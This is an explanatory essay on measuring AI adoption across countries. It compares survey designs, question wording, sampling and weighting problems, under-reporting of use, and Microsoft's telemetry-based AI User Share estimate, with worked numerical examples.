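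Some surveys were not designed to measure an adoption rate. The questionnaire in the OECD's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Firms*, written with the consultancy BCG and the business school INSEAD, begins with screening questions about size, industry, job title, country and whether the firm uses AI. Only firms that pass answer the main questions. This is a sensible way to learn what AI users need from governments, but the share of AI users in the sample depends on the screening rules.

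The European Investment Bank's Investment Survey is more useful for comparing countries. Bick and colleagues cite research that used it to measure firms' adoption of big data analytics and found a pattern across Europe similar to the one in EU-ICT-Firm. This partly supports the ranking of countries by AI use, but it can't confirm the level of use, because a firm can analyse large datasets without using AI.

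### Comparing similar firms

Calvino and colleagues dealt with differences in firm size and sector by going back to individual firms' answers. Access to such data is restricted, so the OECD wrote a single statistical program and sent it to researchers in the 15 countries who could use their own country's official data. Each team ran the same analysis, which estimates how the probability of using AI varies with size among firms of similar age in the same industry. In simplified form:

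P(firm uses AI) = a + b × large + industry effect + age effect

Here "large" is 1 for a large firm and 0 for a small one, so b is the gap between large and small firms that are otherwise alike. Calvino and colleagues found an average gap of 20 percentage points. Differences between industries therefore don't fully explain why large firms use AI more.

However, a common program can't correct for differences in the questions the surveys asked. The national surveys also date from different years between 2017 and 2023, so they largely miss the boom in generative AI. The study is good evidence that AI use rises with firm size in many countries, much more steeply in some than in others, but it doesn't reliably show which country's firms use AI most today.

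Bick and colleagues made a similar adjustment with more recent data on workers. On average, the share of workers using AI was 10.9 percentage points lower in the six European countries they studied than in the US. Differences in age, sex, education, occupation, industry and firm size accounted for 6.1 of those points. With the American mix of workers and firms, Sweden would have almost the same rate as the US, while the UK would fall further behind.

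The adjusted figures are better for judging whether similar workers in two countries are equally likely to use AI. The unadjusted rate is a better starting point for forecasting how many Swedes will use AI at work, because Sweden will not have the American mix of workers and firms.

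## What do people take "using AI" to mean when a survey asks?

Surveys of individuals don't depend on one person knowing what a whole firm does, but respondents still have to judge whether what they do counts as using AI. Some questions give much more guidance on this than others.

### Four questions

Bick and colleagues explain that generative AI creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, give ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then ask workers whether they use it for their job. EU-ICT-HH starts with a similar definition, names six generative AI tools, and asks whether people have used any "to create content", such as text or pictures, in the last three months. People who say yes then tick whether they did so for private purposes, work or formal education.

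In 2024, the EU agency Eurofound asked a broader question in its face-to-face European Working Conditions Survey. It asked workers whether they used AI "that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", with ChatGPT, LLAMA, DALL-E, Midjourney and Jasper as examples. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analyses the answers. The polling company Gallup asks American employees how often they use AI at work. Its headline rate in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) includes everyone who uses it at work at least a few times a year.

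| Survey | Test for using AI | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, early 2026 | Generative AI, for your job | None (asks about present use) | 43% of US workers, 26% to 36% in six European countries |
| EU-ICT-HH, 2025 | Generative AI tools, to create content, for any purpose | Last three months | 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU |
| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | AI that simplifies mental tasks or makes recommendations, at work | None (asks about present use) | 12% of workers in 35 countries |
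| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | AI, at work | At least a few times a year | 53% of US employees |

A teacher who has ChatGPT write exam questions at the end of each term uses AI a few times a year, which is often enough for Gallup to count her as a user. In EU-ICT-HH, her answer would depend on whether a term had ended in the last three months. If Bick and colleagues asked her whether she uses generative AI for her job, she might well say no, because the present tense suggests a habit.

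A warehouse worker who follows a program's suggestions about what to load first would count as an AI user in the Working Conditions Survey on a literal reading, but not in the two surveys of generative AI. But Henseke thinks the product names make most people think of chatbots and similar tools. The phrase "to create content" in EU-ICT-HH may exclude some people who only ask ChatGPT for facts or advice, since they may not feel that they are creating anything.

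The cut-off on a frequency scale can matter even more. The same answers to Gallup's question could give a rate of AI use among American employees of 16% if only daily users count, or 53% with a lower cut-off.

EU-ICT-HH is the largest of these surveys. It reached about 330,000 people in 2025, the first year it covered generative AI, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026). Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports rates of use from 18% in Romania and 20% in Italy to 48% in Denmark. Norway, which is outside the EU, had a rate of 56%. The rate was 64% for people aged 16 to 24 and 7% for those aged 65 to 74.

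Because use falls so steeply with age, the sample's age range visibly affects the measured rate. Eurostat puts Finland's rate for 2025 at 46%, but Statistics Finland's *Tekoälyn käyttö yleistynyt nopeasti* (2026), which includes people up to 89, puts it at 41%. Only 4% of Finns aged 75 to 89 used generative AI. If they make up about 12% of the wider age range, they account for the whole difference.

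The Finnish rate then rose to 58% in 2026. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* describes a Eurobarometer poll from February and March 2026. Its weekly rate of 40% is higher than the three-month rate of 33%, even though the longer period should give the higher rate. Growth in use could explain the difference. If use grew across the EU in the same proportion as in Finland, the three-month rate would have reached about 47% in 2026.

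The work figures from EU-ICT-HH are easy to misread. Eurostat writes that over 50% of people in the main working-age groups use generative AI for work. This must mean over 50% of the AI users in those groups, because data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* puts work use at about a fifth of everyone aged 25 to 64. Henseke calculates that roughly 15% of all people aged 16 to 74 use it for work. If six in ten people in that age range have jobs, that is about 25% of workers. Bick and colleagues report that their rates for European workers are similar to those in EU-ICT-HH.

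Henseke also cites a telephone survey of EU workers in 2024 and 2025, in which 30% had used "AI-powered tools" for work in the previous 12 months. That is two and a half times the rate in the Working Conditions Survey. The later date, the 12-month period and the vague term would all raise the figure, but the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

### What people hear in the word "AI"

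Gallup tested how people understand survey questions about AI before it added AI to its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. In November and December 2025, local interviewers went through draft questions with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK to learn how they arrived at their answers. Lau and Nugroho describe the results in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*.

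When interviewers asked people what AI meant to them, without giving examples, they mostly talked about chatbots. They often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems businesses use for predictions. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as a name for AI in general. A question about AI may therefore get much the same answers as a question about generative AI. It may also have got different answers before ChatGPT existed, because what people take a question to mean can change over the years even if its wording doesn't.

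Gallup tried defining AI as something that lets computers do what usually requires human thinking. This definition confused people more than it helped them in all four countries, so the similar phrase about "complex mental tasks" in the Working Conditions Survey may also confuse people. Gallup's final definition names particular tools and lists common uses, including answering questions, so it should include people whom the phrase "to create content" may miss.

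The interviews also showed that "daily" was too broad to be the highest answer on the frequency scale. It combined people who use AI once a day with people who use it many times a day, and the two groups differed strongly in how they used AI and how they felt about it. Gallup added separate answers for them. With "daily" as the highest answer, a survey would show no change if all once-a-day users began using AI every hour.

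The World Poll first asks people whether they have heard of AI, and those who haven't skip the questions about use. This is sensible in countries where AI is still little known, but it leaves two possible denominators for the adoption rate. If 60% of respondents have heard of AI and half of those use it, the rate is 30% of all respondents or 50% of those asked about use.

With an average of 12 people per country, the interviews can reveal a misunderstanding but can't show how common it is or whether it is more common in India than in the UK.

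### Different product names for different countries

Gallup chooses the product names in its definition to suit each country. National statistical offices also choose their own examples, but without coordinating. The *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, compares existing survey questions. Brazil's household survey lists ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and the Meta AI assistant inside WhatsApp, while Austria's survey lists DeepL, a translation tool.

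Naming locally popular products in the question can make answers more comparable across countries. A Brazilian who uses only the assistant in WhatsApp may not realize that a question about ChatGPT and Midjourney applies to her, and a Chinese user of DeepSeek may say no to a list of American products. Using the same list in every country would make AI use look relatively higher where the listed products are popular.

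But naming local products can also change what people count as using AI. Someone who has typed one question into Meta AI sees the product named if they live in Brazil, but elsewhere has to work out that this was using AI. Austrians who use only DeepL are also reminded to count it, while other users of translation tools get no such reminder. If Brazil or Austria has a higher rate than its neighbors, some of the difference may come from which products the survey lists.

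A survey could measure this by showing a random half of respondents in each country the same list used in every other country, and the other half a local list. Comparing the halves would show how many more people report using AI when they see local names, and whether that difference varies by country.

The surveys in ITU's comparison differ in the period they ask about as well as in the products they name. Austria's asks whether people have ever used AI tools, the United Nations Development Programme's asks about the past 12 months, Brazil's about the past three months and the UK's about the past month. South Korea's 2023 survey asked which AI services people knew or had experience of, which mixes awareness with use. Rates from these surveys would differ even if people in all the countries used AI equally.

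### AI that people don't notice

Surveys cannot count AI use that respondents are unaware of. Companies have added AI-written summaries to search results and built AI into phones, email and office software. Even attentive users may not know what to answer, because some companies advertise ordinary automation as AI. The ITU slide deck *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* lists this among the main difficulties.

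The ITU's expert group concluded that household surveys should ask only about conscious use, where people know that they are using AI, but it has defined conscious use in two ways. Its ITU report includes people who know that a company has added AI to an app they already use. ITU's *Measuring AI through Household Surveys* (2025), a set of slides from a month later, also requires that people have decided to use it. Someone who reads a search summary labelled "AI Overview" meets the first definition but arguably not the second. Because so many people use search engines, the choice of definition could change the adoption rate a great deal.

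Conscious use can also rise even if behavior stays the same. If a phone maker renames its photo editor an AI editor, some of its customers will report using AI in the next survey.

The expert group advised against asking simply "Have you used AI?" It recommended asking about particular activities, such as getting information from a chatbot, or about areas of life, such as education and work. People recognize activities more easily, but the list needs frequent updates. Areas of life change less, but people may not connect AI with them unless the question gives examples. The group did not choose between the two and called for more interviews like Gallup's. It agreed on five priorities for new statistics: use, awareness, frequency, area of life and activity.

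The group also proposed a common definition of AI as technologies that imitate logical reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. It is meant for people who design questionnaires and train interviewers, because some members feared that technical terms would confuse respondents. Gallup's interviews later supported this concern.

These recommendations would improve most national questions but may not make countries comparable. The group suggests calculating overall use from the answers about specific uses, and a longer list of uses gives people more chances to say yes. In the American survey of firms, listing technologies raised the rate by three quarters. Countries would therefore need to use the same list, but the 2025 report doesn't contain one. The ITU planned to renew the group in 2026 to propose actual questions.

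### Workers in seven countries

Bick and colleagues avoided many of these problems by asking the same question at the same time in the US, the UK, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. They surveyed workers in May and June 2025 and again in January and February 2026, when 20,916 people took part, all from an online panel. The questionnaire opens with questions from each country's official labour force survey to establish who was at work in the previous week. The AI question copies one about computers that the US government asked workers every few years between 1984 and 2003.

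In 2026 the adoption rate was 32% across the six European countries and 43% in the US. The gap was wider for the share of working hours spent using AI, which in the US was roughly double that in Sweden, the Netherlands and the UK, and more than triple that in Germany, France and Italy.

If people who use AI work about the same hours as everyone else, then

share of all work hours = adoption rate × share of users' hours

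which makes it possible to separate the two parts of the gap. The British and Italian hours in this table follow from the ratios just given, so they are approximate.

| | US | UK | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI | 43% | 36.3% | 25.6% |
| Share of all work hours spent using AI | 5.2% | about 2.6% | under 1.8% |
| Share of users' work hours | 12% | about 7% | under 7% |

The American adoption rate is 1.2 times the British one, but American users spend about 1.7 times as much of their working day with AI as British users do. Most of the difference between the two countries is therefore in intensity. The US is well ahead of Italy on both adoption and intensity.

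The estimates of hours are rough because people reported their time in ranges. For each day of use, they chose between less than 15 minutes, 15 to 60 minutes, one to four hours, and more than four hours. Bick and colleagues converted these to 7.5, 37.5, 150 and 240 minutes, so 65 minutes of use counts as 150 and eight hours counts as 240. The comparison between countries should be more reliable than the 5.2% itself, because the same conversion applies everywhere. It would still be off if, say, Americans in the one-to-four-hour group were mostly near four hours and Italians mostly near one. It is also unclear what people count as time spent using AI. A programmer who sets an AI agent to work for three hours and goes to meetings might answer three hours or ten minutes.

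The European Central Bank (ECB) has much higher figures for Europe from its Consumer Expectations Survey, which covers 11 euro area countries. The share of workers using AI rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). Even the 2025 rate is above every European rate that Bick and colleagues found in early 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*, 44% of workers used AI at work at least weekly in August 2026 and 18% used it daily.

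Сизов (2026) reports in *Використання штучного інтелекту європейськими працівниками не меньше ніж в США* that the ECB considers weekly use in the euro area comparable with that in the US. Gallup's American figures of 53% overall and 16% daily do look almost the same as the ECB's 52% and 18%. But the two surveys used different questionnaires and samples, and nobody knows how Americans would have answered the ECB's. Bick and colleagues are more convincing on the gap between the US and Europe, at least for early 2026, because they kept the question the same. The number of European workers who use AI is much less certain than the gap.

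Surveys of the same country can differ by more than the seven countries do in the seven-country survey. *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, a 2026 study of nearly 10,000 German employees, found that 64% used AI tools but only 20% used them frequently. In the seven-country survey, Germany's rate was among the three lowest and below the UK's 36%. For the US, Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* cites an October 2025 Pew report in which roughly one in five workers used AI on the job, less than half the 43% reported a few months later.

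### Do people hide their AI use?

Some people may know that they use AI but not admit it, and at work they have reasons to keep quiet. MindBlog (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study with four experiments and 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and others did see them that way. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* describes 13 more experiments, with over 5,000 participants, in which admitting to AI use lowered trust.

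People who hide their AI use from a manager may still report it in a survey, though. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 62% of 180 chatbot users told the researchers that they had concealed their use from someone.

Embarrassment can also reduce use itself. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers in the US to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. When their evaluator could see how much they relied on the recommendations, the workers followed them less often and did worse work. A survey that found less AI use in workplaces where evaluators can see it would be correct.

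The best-known evidence of under-reporting comes from students. In *Underreporting of AI use* (CHI 2026), Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90%. Other students who saw the results mostly attributed the gap to shame and a fear of seeming unable to do the work. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas argues that the true rate is close to 90%.

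This is less convincing than it sounds because students may be overestimating their peers' use, as the American broadcaster KQED points out. The comparison has another problem if the question asked about "a representative friend", as Imas describes it in the Chicago Booth Review interview. If 60% of students use AI, then a typical student uses it, and every student who knows this should say yes. The peer figure could then be close to 100% with nobody lying. The answers about frequency are harder to explain this way. Students most often reported using AI zero or one day a week, but the median answer for peers was four to five days. Either shame or a mistaken idea of what other students do could produce that gap.

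Usage records are a better check than opinions about peers. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people described how they used chatbots and then donated their chat histories. They understated their use of chatbots for subjective personal questions. When such a use was among the three most common in their histories, they left it out of their descriptions or put it near the bottom 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. The study shows that people misreport what they use AI for, which is a problem for the EU-ICT-HH question about purposes. Because everyone in the study was a known user, it doesn't show how many users would deny using AI at all.

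Researchers have techniques for getting more honest answers, but *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of the evidence, warns that these can confuse people or make a topic seem more sensitive. Switching to a web form may be simpler, since people tend to admit more on one than to an interviewer. EU-ICT-HH uses face-to-face interviews, telephone calls and online forms, so any under-reporting could vary between countries for that reason alone.

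Answers could also depend on what employers want. Imas agrees with his Chicago Booth Review interviewer that workers might exaggerate their AI use where employers encourage it. Bick and colleagues find that differences in whether firms encourage AI use statistically account for nearly all of the adoption gap between the US and Europe. They treat encouragement as a likely cause of use, but it may also make people more willing to report it.

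Suppose all American users admitted to using AI and nobody falsely claimed to use it. For hidden use to explain the whole gap, with European workers having the same true rate of 43%, about a quarter of European users would have to deny using AI (1 − 32/43 ≈ 0.26). In Italy, 40% of users would have to deny it. These are large shares for an online survey that no employer sees.

AI use outside work is a further check, because people have no employer to fear or please when they report it. Americans led there too, with rates 11% to 41% higher than in the six European countries. Fear of employers therefore can't explain the whole American lead, though it may explain why the lead is larger at work (18% to 68%).

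## Who is left out of international surveys of AI users?

Even with a clear question, a survey overstates national AI use if it misses people who would have answered no. Ipsos (2026) polled about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google in September and October 2025. It found that 84% of Nigerians and 83% of Indians had used generative AI in the past 12 months, compared with 40% of Americans. Every interview was online, so people without internet access could not take part.

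### Random addresses and volunteers

Pew Research Center recruits its American panel by post. It draws random addresses from a Postal Service file that covers 90% to 98% of the population, and asks for the adult in each household with the next birthday, so that households don't simply put forward whoever is most eager to take surveys. The panel is a probability sample because nearly every adult has a known chance of being invited. Panel members can also answer by telephone, as 130 of 3,507 respondents did in March 2026.

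Most people who get an invitation never take part, though. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), 12% of the people it approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited joined the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active, and 87% of the members it sampled in March responded. Multiplying these gives

0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.87 ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. Random selection ensures that the invitations go to a cross-section of the country, but the 3% who end up answering may still differ from everyone else.

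Outside the US, Ipsos used opt-in panels and "river sampling", which recruits people while they browse websites. Companies that work this way usually set quotas, such as 120 women aged 18 to 34, and turn away further applicants from a group once its quota is full. Quotas give the sample the right mix of ages and sexes, but within each group the company accepts whoever applies.

Ipsos (2026) says that a margin of error doesn't apply to such samples, and instead reports a "credibility interval" of plus or minus 5.3 percentage points for each country. That interval doesn't account for people who could never have joined.

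### What weights can and cannot repair

Both kinds of survey weight their results to match known population totals, often by raking. Raking adjusts the weights for one trait at a time and repeats until all the traits match. For example, a sample of 100 people might contain 40 graduates and 20 non-graduates under 45, and 20 graduates and 20 non-graduates aged 45 or over.

| | Under 45 | Graduates |
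|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sample | 60% | 60% |
| After adjusting for age | 50% | 58.3% |
| After adjusting for education | 45.1% | 30% |
| After adjusting for age again | 50% | 30.7% |
| Population | 50% | 30% |

Correcting education upsets the age balance, but less each time, and after a few more rounds both columns match the population.

Raking cannot correct for differences between people with the same traits. Suppose 30% of retired women without a degree use AI, and those who do are twice as likely as the others to join an online panel. The share of users among the women in the panel will be

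(2 × 0.30) / (2 × 0.30 + 0.70) ≈ 46%

If the weights depend only on age, sex, education and employment, all these women get the same weight, so the rate for the group stays at 46%. The same imbalance would turn a true rate of 10% into 18%, and 60% into 75%. The proportional error is therefore largest where AI use is rare. Countries would still rank correctly if AI users were twice as likely as non-users to join in every country, but nobody has shown that the imbalance is the same in Lagos as in Berlin.

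Pew reduces the problem by also weighting its American panel on how often people use the internet, which is much more closely related to AI use than age or region is. It takes the population totals for internet use from a separate survey. Ipsos weighted its samples outside the US on gender, age, region and, where figures were available, education. It could not have weighted offline people up to their proper share because its samples had none.

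### People who are offline

Coverage error is the error that arises when part of the population could never have been sampled. For an online poll, its size follows from

national rate = c × (rate among people online) + (1 − c) × (rate among people offline)

where c is the share of the population that is online. Take two more invented countries, Erland and Forland, where nobody uses AI offline.

| | Erland | Forland |
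|---|---|---|
| Share online (c) | 35% | 95% |
| AI use among people online | 60% | 45% |
| AI use among people offline | 0% | 0% |
| National rate | 21% | 43% |

An online poll would put Erland's rate of AI use 15 points above Forland's, although its true rate is about half of Forland's. If nobody offline uses AI, the poll overstates the national rate by a factor of 1/c, where c is the share of people who are online. That factor is almost three in Erland and 1.05 in Forland. The result changes little if a few offline people do use AI. If 5% of Erland's offline people used a chatbot on a relative's phone, the national rate would still be only 24%.

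Online polls can also get trends wrong. If the share of Erland's population that is online rose to 45% and AI use among people online stayed at 60%, the national rate would rise from 21% to 27%, but an online poll would show no growth.

The formula also makes online polls look more representative than they are, because panels don't reach everyone who is online. A market trader who uses a prepaid phone for WhatsApp counts as an internet user in most statistics, but she is unlikely to use her data to answer a questionnaire about AI.

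### Checking the Google poll

Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) reports chatbot use of 40% in the US, 57% in Europe, 63% in Asia-Pacific and 74% in emerging markets. Microsoft (2026) estimates the opposite order for the second half of 2025, with rates of 24.7% in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South.

A Pew survey from early 2025 can be used to check the poll without relying on telemetry. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, asked people in 25 countries how much they had heard or read about AI. The interviews were face to face in ten countries, including India, Nigeria, Brazil and South Africa, so they could include people who are offline. People who have never heard of AI are unlikely to report using it, so the share who have heard of it should be an upper limit on the share who report using it.

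| | Used generative AI in the past 12 months (Ipsos, autumn 2025) | Had heard at least a little about AI (Poushter and colleagues, early 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 84% | 61% |
| India | 83% | 46% |
| Brazil | 74% | 69% |
| South Africa | 70% | 61% |
| Germany | 47% | 96% |
| US | 40% | 95% |

In the first four countries, more people told Ipsos they used generative AI than told Pew they had heard of AI. Ipsos did its interviews at least five months later, and awareness must have grown in the meantime. Some people may also know the name ChatGPT without connecting it with AI. These two explanations might account for Brazil's five-point gap, but hardly for India's 37-point gap. Non-response can't fully explain India's gap either, because about 19% of Indians gave Pew no answer, and even if all of them had heard of AI, awareness would reach only 65%.

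Awareness of AI is useful only as an upper limit on how many people use it. In South Korea, 21% had heard a lot about AI, compared with 53% in Japan, yet Ipsos found much higher use in South Korea (64%, compared with 42% in Japan).

Ipsos polls of this kind are reasonable evidence about people who are online and willing to take surveys. The Nigerian newspaper Vanguard correctly described the sample as representing the country's online population. But BusinessDay reported that 88% of "Nigerian adults" had used a chatbot, well above a global average of 62%. The 88% comes from a broader question about any AI tool, which had a global average of 66%. Nigeria's figure was 84% on the question that had the 62% average.

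The American figure has a different problem, which is that Ipsos took its US sample from a probability panel and all the others from opt-in sources. The US came last of the 21 countries. The survey of workers by Bick and colleagues used the same opt-in panel company in every country, and it found Americans more likely to use AI outside work than the British, Germans, French and Italians. In the Ipsos poll, all four were ahead of the US by 7 to 19 points.

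The change of sampling method affected only the US and probably explains a good part of the reversal. The surveys also covered different groups, workers in one and all adults in the other, but this difference applied in every country. The sampling change may not explain the whole reversal, since Microsoft's estimates also put the US behind France. Ipsos could test this by asking an American opt-in sample the same questions.

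### Two other surveys of 37 countries

Gallup's World Poll should eventually give better figures. It has traditionally interviewed about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each country, by telephone or face to face, so it can include people who are offline. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported the first AI results in September 2026, for 37 of about 140 planned countries.

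*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that a median of 81% of people were aware of AI tools and a median of 43% used them daily. Gallup told Gault that an employed person counts as a daily user if they use AI every day either for work or for personal reasons.

It is unclear which group the 43% refers to. Lau and Nugroho explain that Gallup does not ask people who have not heard of AI about their use of it. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports some of the attitude results as shares of adults who are aware of AI. If the 43% is also a share of aware adults, it would equal 35% of all adults in a country where 81% are aware. If it is a share of people who have ever used AI, the percentage of all adults would be lower still.

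American figures suggest that Gallup's median of 43% is not a share of all adults. In Pew's February 2026 poll, 24% of American adults, or about half of chatbot users, used chatbots daily. The 43% is close to that share of users, but as a share of all adults it would put the typical country far above the US. Gallup's question covers more than chatbots, which might explain part of such a gap. The 43% is not reliable as an adoption rate until Gallup's base is clear.

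The medians will also change as Gallup adds countries. Diego-Rosell told Gault that he had not yet seen results from Germany or France. A median gives Malta the same weight as the US, so it isn't the share of the 37 countries' combined population that uses AI.

Pew released its own 37-country survey the same month, covering a different set of countries that includes Germany and France. The report, presented in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), covers awareness, attitudes and trust in regulators, but has no chapter on use. Its awareness figures can update the upper limit on adoption but can't replace an adoption rate.

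### How the interview takes place

Interviewing people offline makes it harder to use the same method everywhere. In its 2025 survey, Pew interviewed people by phone in 13 countries, most of them rich, and in person in ten, most of them middle-income. The average sample outside the US was about 1,180 people.

If people's willingness to admit they have never heard of AI depends on whether they are interviewed in person or by telephone, the difference will look like one between rich and poor countries. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per person and the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI. Interview method is unlikely to explain a correlation that strong, but it could add or remove a few points.

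Pew could estimate the method's effect by assigning the method at random for some respondents in one country. An online poll avoids this problem but excludes everyone who is offline. That makes it a poor choice for a country like Erland, where the coverage error is 39 points.

### Careless and false answers

People who take surveys for money may click through without reading or lie about who they are. Opt-in panels are more exposed to this than probability panels because anyone can apply to join, perhaps several times under different names. Their low pay also encourages people to rush. The company that supplied Bick and colleagues with respondents charged $1.74 to $3.89 per completed survey, so the respondents presumably received less, while Pew pays its panel members $5 to $20.

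If a share f of respondents answer falsely, and a share q of those say they use AI, then

measured rate = (1 − f) × true rate + f × q

Suppose 10% of respondents answer at random, so that q is one half. A survey would then measure a true rate of 10% as 14%, and a true rate of 60% as 59%. If the same 10% always say yes, perhaps because they expect a no to end the survey, the measured rates would be 19% and 64%. False answers distort estimates most where few people use AI, and they make countries look more alike than they are.

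Pew checks for people who leave most questions blank or always choose the first or last answer. In March 2026 it removed five of 3,512 completed interviews. Bick and colleagues also filter out low-quality responses. Such checks catch careless people more easily than dishonest ones, who have good reason to give plausible answers.

Some of the Ipsos results look like automatic agreement. The survey listed 14 uses of AI, from schoolwork to companionship. In both India and Nigeria, a majority of AI users said yes to each of the 14, while in the US only six uses got a majority. Indian and Nigerian panel members may really use AI this widely, since people who join panels there are probably unusually keen on technology. But respondents who say yes to whatever they see would produce the same pattern. Asking whether respondents use an invented AI product would help separate the two explanations, because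 every yes would be false.

Odd survey results can come from the wording of questions rather than from unreliable respondents. In Poland, 58% said they had used an AI tool and 62% said they had used generative AI, although the second figure should not be higher because generative AI is a kind of AI. But "not sure" answers fell from 19% on the first question to 9% on the second, which named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The names probably helped people recognize what they had been using.

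### Age limits

Microsoft's estimates are for people aged 15 to 64, EU-ICT-HH covers ages 16 to 74, and the Ipsos and Pew surveys include all adults. These limits matter more in countries with many older people. The EU's 33% for 2025 includes people aged 65 to 74, whose rate was only 7%. If that oldest group makes up 14% of the range, leaving it out raises the rate to

(33 − 0.14 × 7) / 0.86 ≈ 37%

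In a much younger country with the same overall rate, where the group makes up only 4%, leaving it out would raise the rate by about one point. Switching age ranges would therefore change the gap between the two countries by three points, even if nobody's behavior changed. Statistical offices can prevent this fairly cheaply by publishing rates for narrow age bands, so that readers can calculate the rate for whatever range they need.

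### What a good panel can do

A well-run opt-in panel can still be accurate. Bick and colleagues model their survey on an American one. That survey closely matches official statistics on earnings, hours worked, industry, time in the current job and working from home, even though its designers did not use any of these traits to choose respondents. In Europe, the mix of industries among respondents also resembles the official one, though respondents were not chosen by industry there either.

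This is better evidence than a match on age or sex, which quotas and raking produce in any sample. It is indirect, though, because a panel with the right number of nurses and builders could still over-represent those who like new software. The best checks for this bias are the matches with EU-ICT-HH in Europe and, for ChatGPT use in the US, with a random-address survey that included people without internet access.

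The defence applies to workers in seven rich countries, where few people are offline and official surveys are available to check against. It doesn't apply to a 21-country poll that includes India and Nigeria. Even if every Nigerian who gave Pew no answer had heard of AI, the share who had heard of it in early 2025 would have been 68%, 16 points below the online figure. A face-to-face probability sample of 1,000 Nigerians would have a margin of error of about three points, or somewhat more after accounting for weighting and for interviewing neighbors in clusters. Even a fairly small survey of that kind would estimate the national rate more accurately than a much larger online poll.

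## Can technology companies' own records show how many people use AI in each country?

Face-to-face surveys reach people who are offline, but they are slow and expensive to repeat. Technology companies already hold records that cover far more countries and grow continuously. These records don't depend on people remembering what they did or realizing that they were using AI. However, each company sees only its own customers, so using its records to estimate how many people in a country use AI requires several assumptions.

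### How Microsoft calculates AI User Share

AI User Share is Microsoft's estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, sum up the method in one line:

AI User Share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

The full calculation has five steps.

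The estimate starts with Windows computers and tablets whose owners let Microsoft collect diagnostic data. The data include visits to 19 AI tools, among them ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot. Misra and colleagues exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month. According to Our World in Data, those 90 minutes can include any activity Microsoft tracks, and a single visit to one of the tools is enough for someone to count as an AI user.

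The second step deals with people who refuse to share their data, which in parts of Europe is the vast majority. If a country's opt-in rate α is below the global average ᾱ, Misra and colleagues blend its raw share of AI users γ with the global average share γ̄:

adjusted share = γ × α/ᾱ + γ̄ × (1 − α/ᾱ)

Next, they allow for people without a computer. They divide the number of active Windows devices by Windows' share of the market to estimate how many computers and tablets a country has in total, then divide by its working-age population. They convert this device ratio into a factor:

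device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (ratio − lowest ratio) / (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

The country with the fewest devices per person gets a factor of 0.1, and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1.

The fourth step adds phone use, which Windows records don't cover. The web analytics company StatCounter estimates the shares of each country's web traffic that come from phones and computers. If a country has twice as much phone traffic as computer traffic, Misra and colleagues assume that twice as many people there use AI on a phone as on a computer.

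Finally, they subtract people who use AI on both, so as not to count them twice. They assume that the two habits are statistically independent, which makes the overlap the desktop share d times the mobile share m:

AI User Share = d + m − d × m

In an invented country, Gorland, 40% of the Windows users in Microsoft's data use AI. Its opt-in rate is half the global average, and the global share of AI users is 15%. Gorland has 64 devices per 100 working-age people, compared with 5 in the lowest country and 85 at the 90th percentile. Its mobile and desktop traffic are equal.

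| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share | | 40% |
| Blend with the global average | 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 15% | 27.5% |
| Apply the device factor | 27.5% × 0.764 | 21% on computers |
| Apply the mobile ratio | 21% × 1 | 21% on phones |
| Subtract the overlap | 21% + 21% − 4.4% | 37.6% |

The last step greatly affects the estimate. If exactly the same people used AI on phones and on computers, Gorland's rate would be 21%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups probably overlap more than they assume, and expect a slight overestimate, but it could be larger. If two thirds of Gorland's computer users also used AI on their phones, the rate would be 28%, almost ten points below the estimate. Researchers could check this fairly cheaply by surveying AI users about whether they use it on a computer, a phone or both.

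### Which countries the assumptions favour

The 90-minute filter raises the estimate wherever people own computers that they rarely turn on. Suppose that 60 of every 100 computer users are active enough to pass the filter, and that 24 of those 60 use AI but only 4 of the other 40 do. The rate among all 100 is 28%, but Microsoft would start from 40% (24 of 60) and apply it to everyone with a device.

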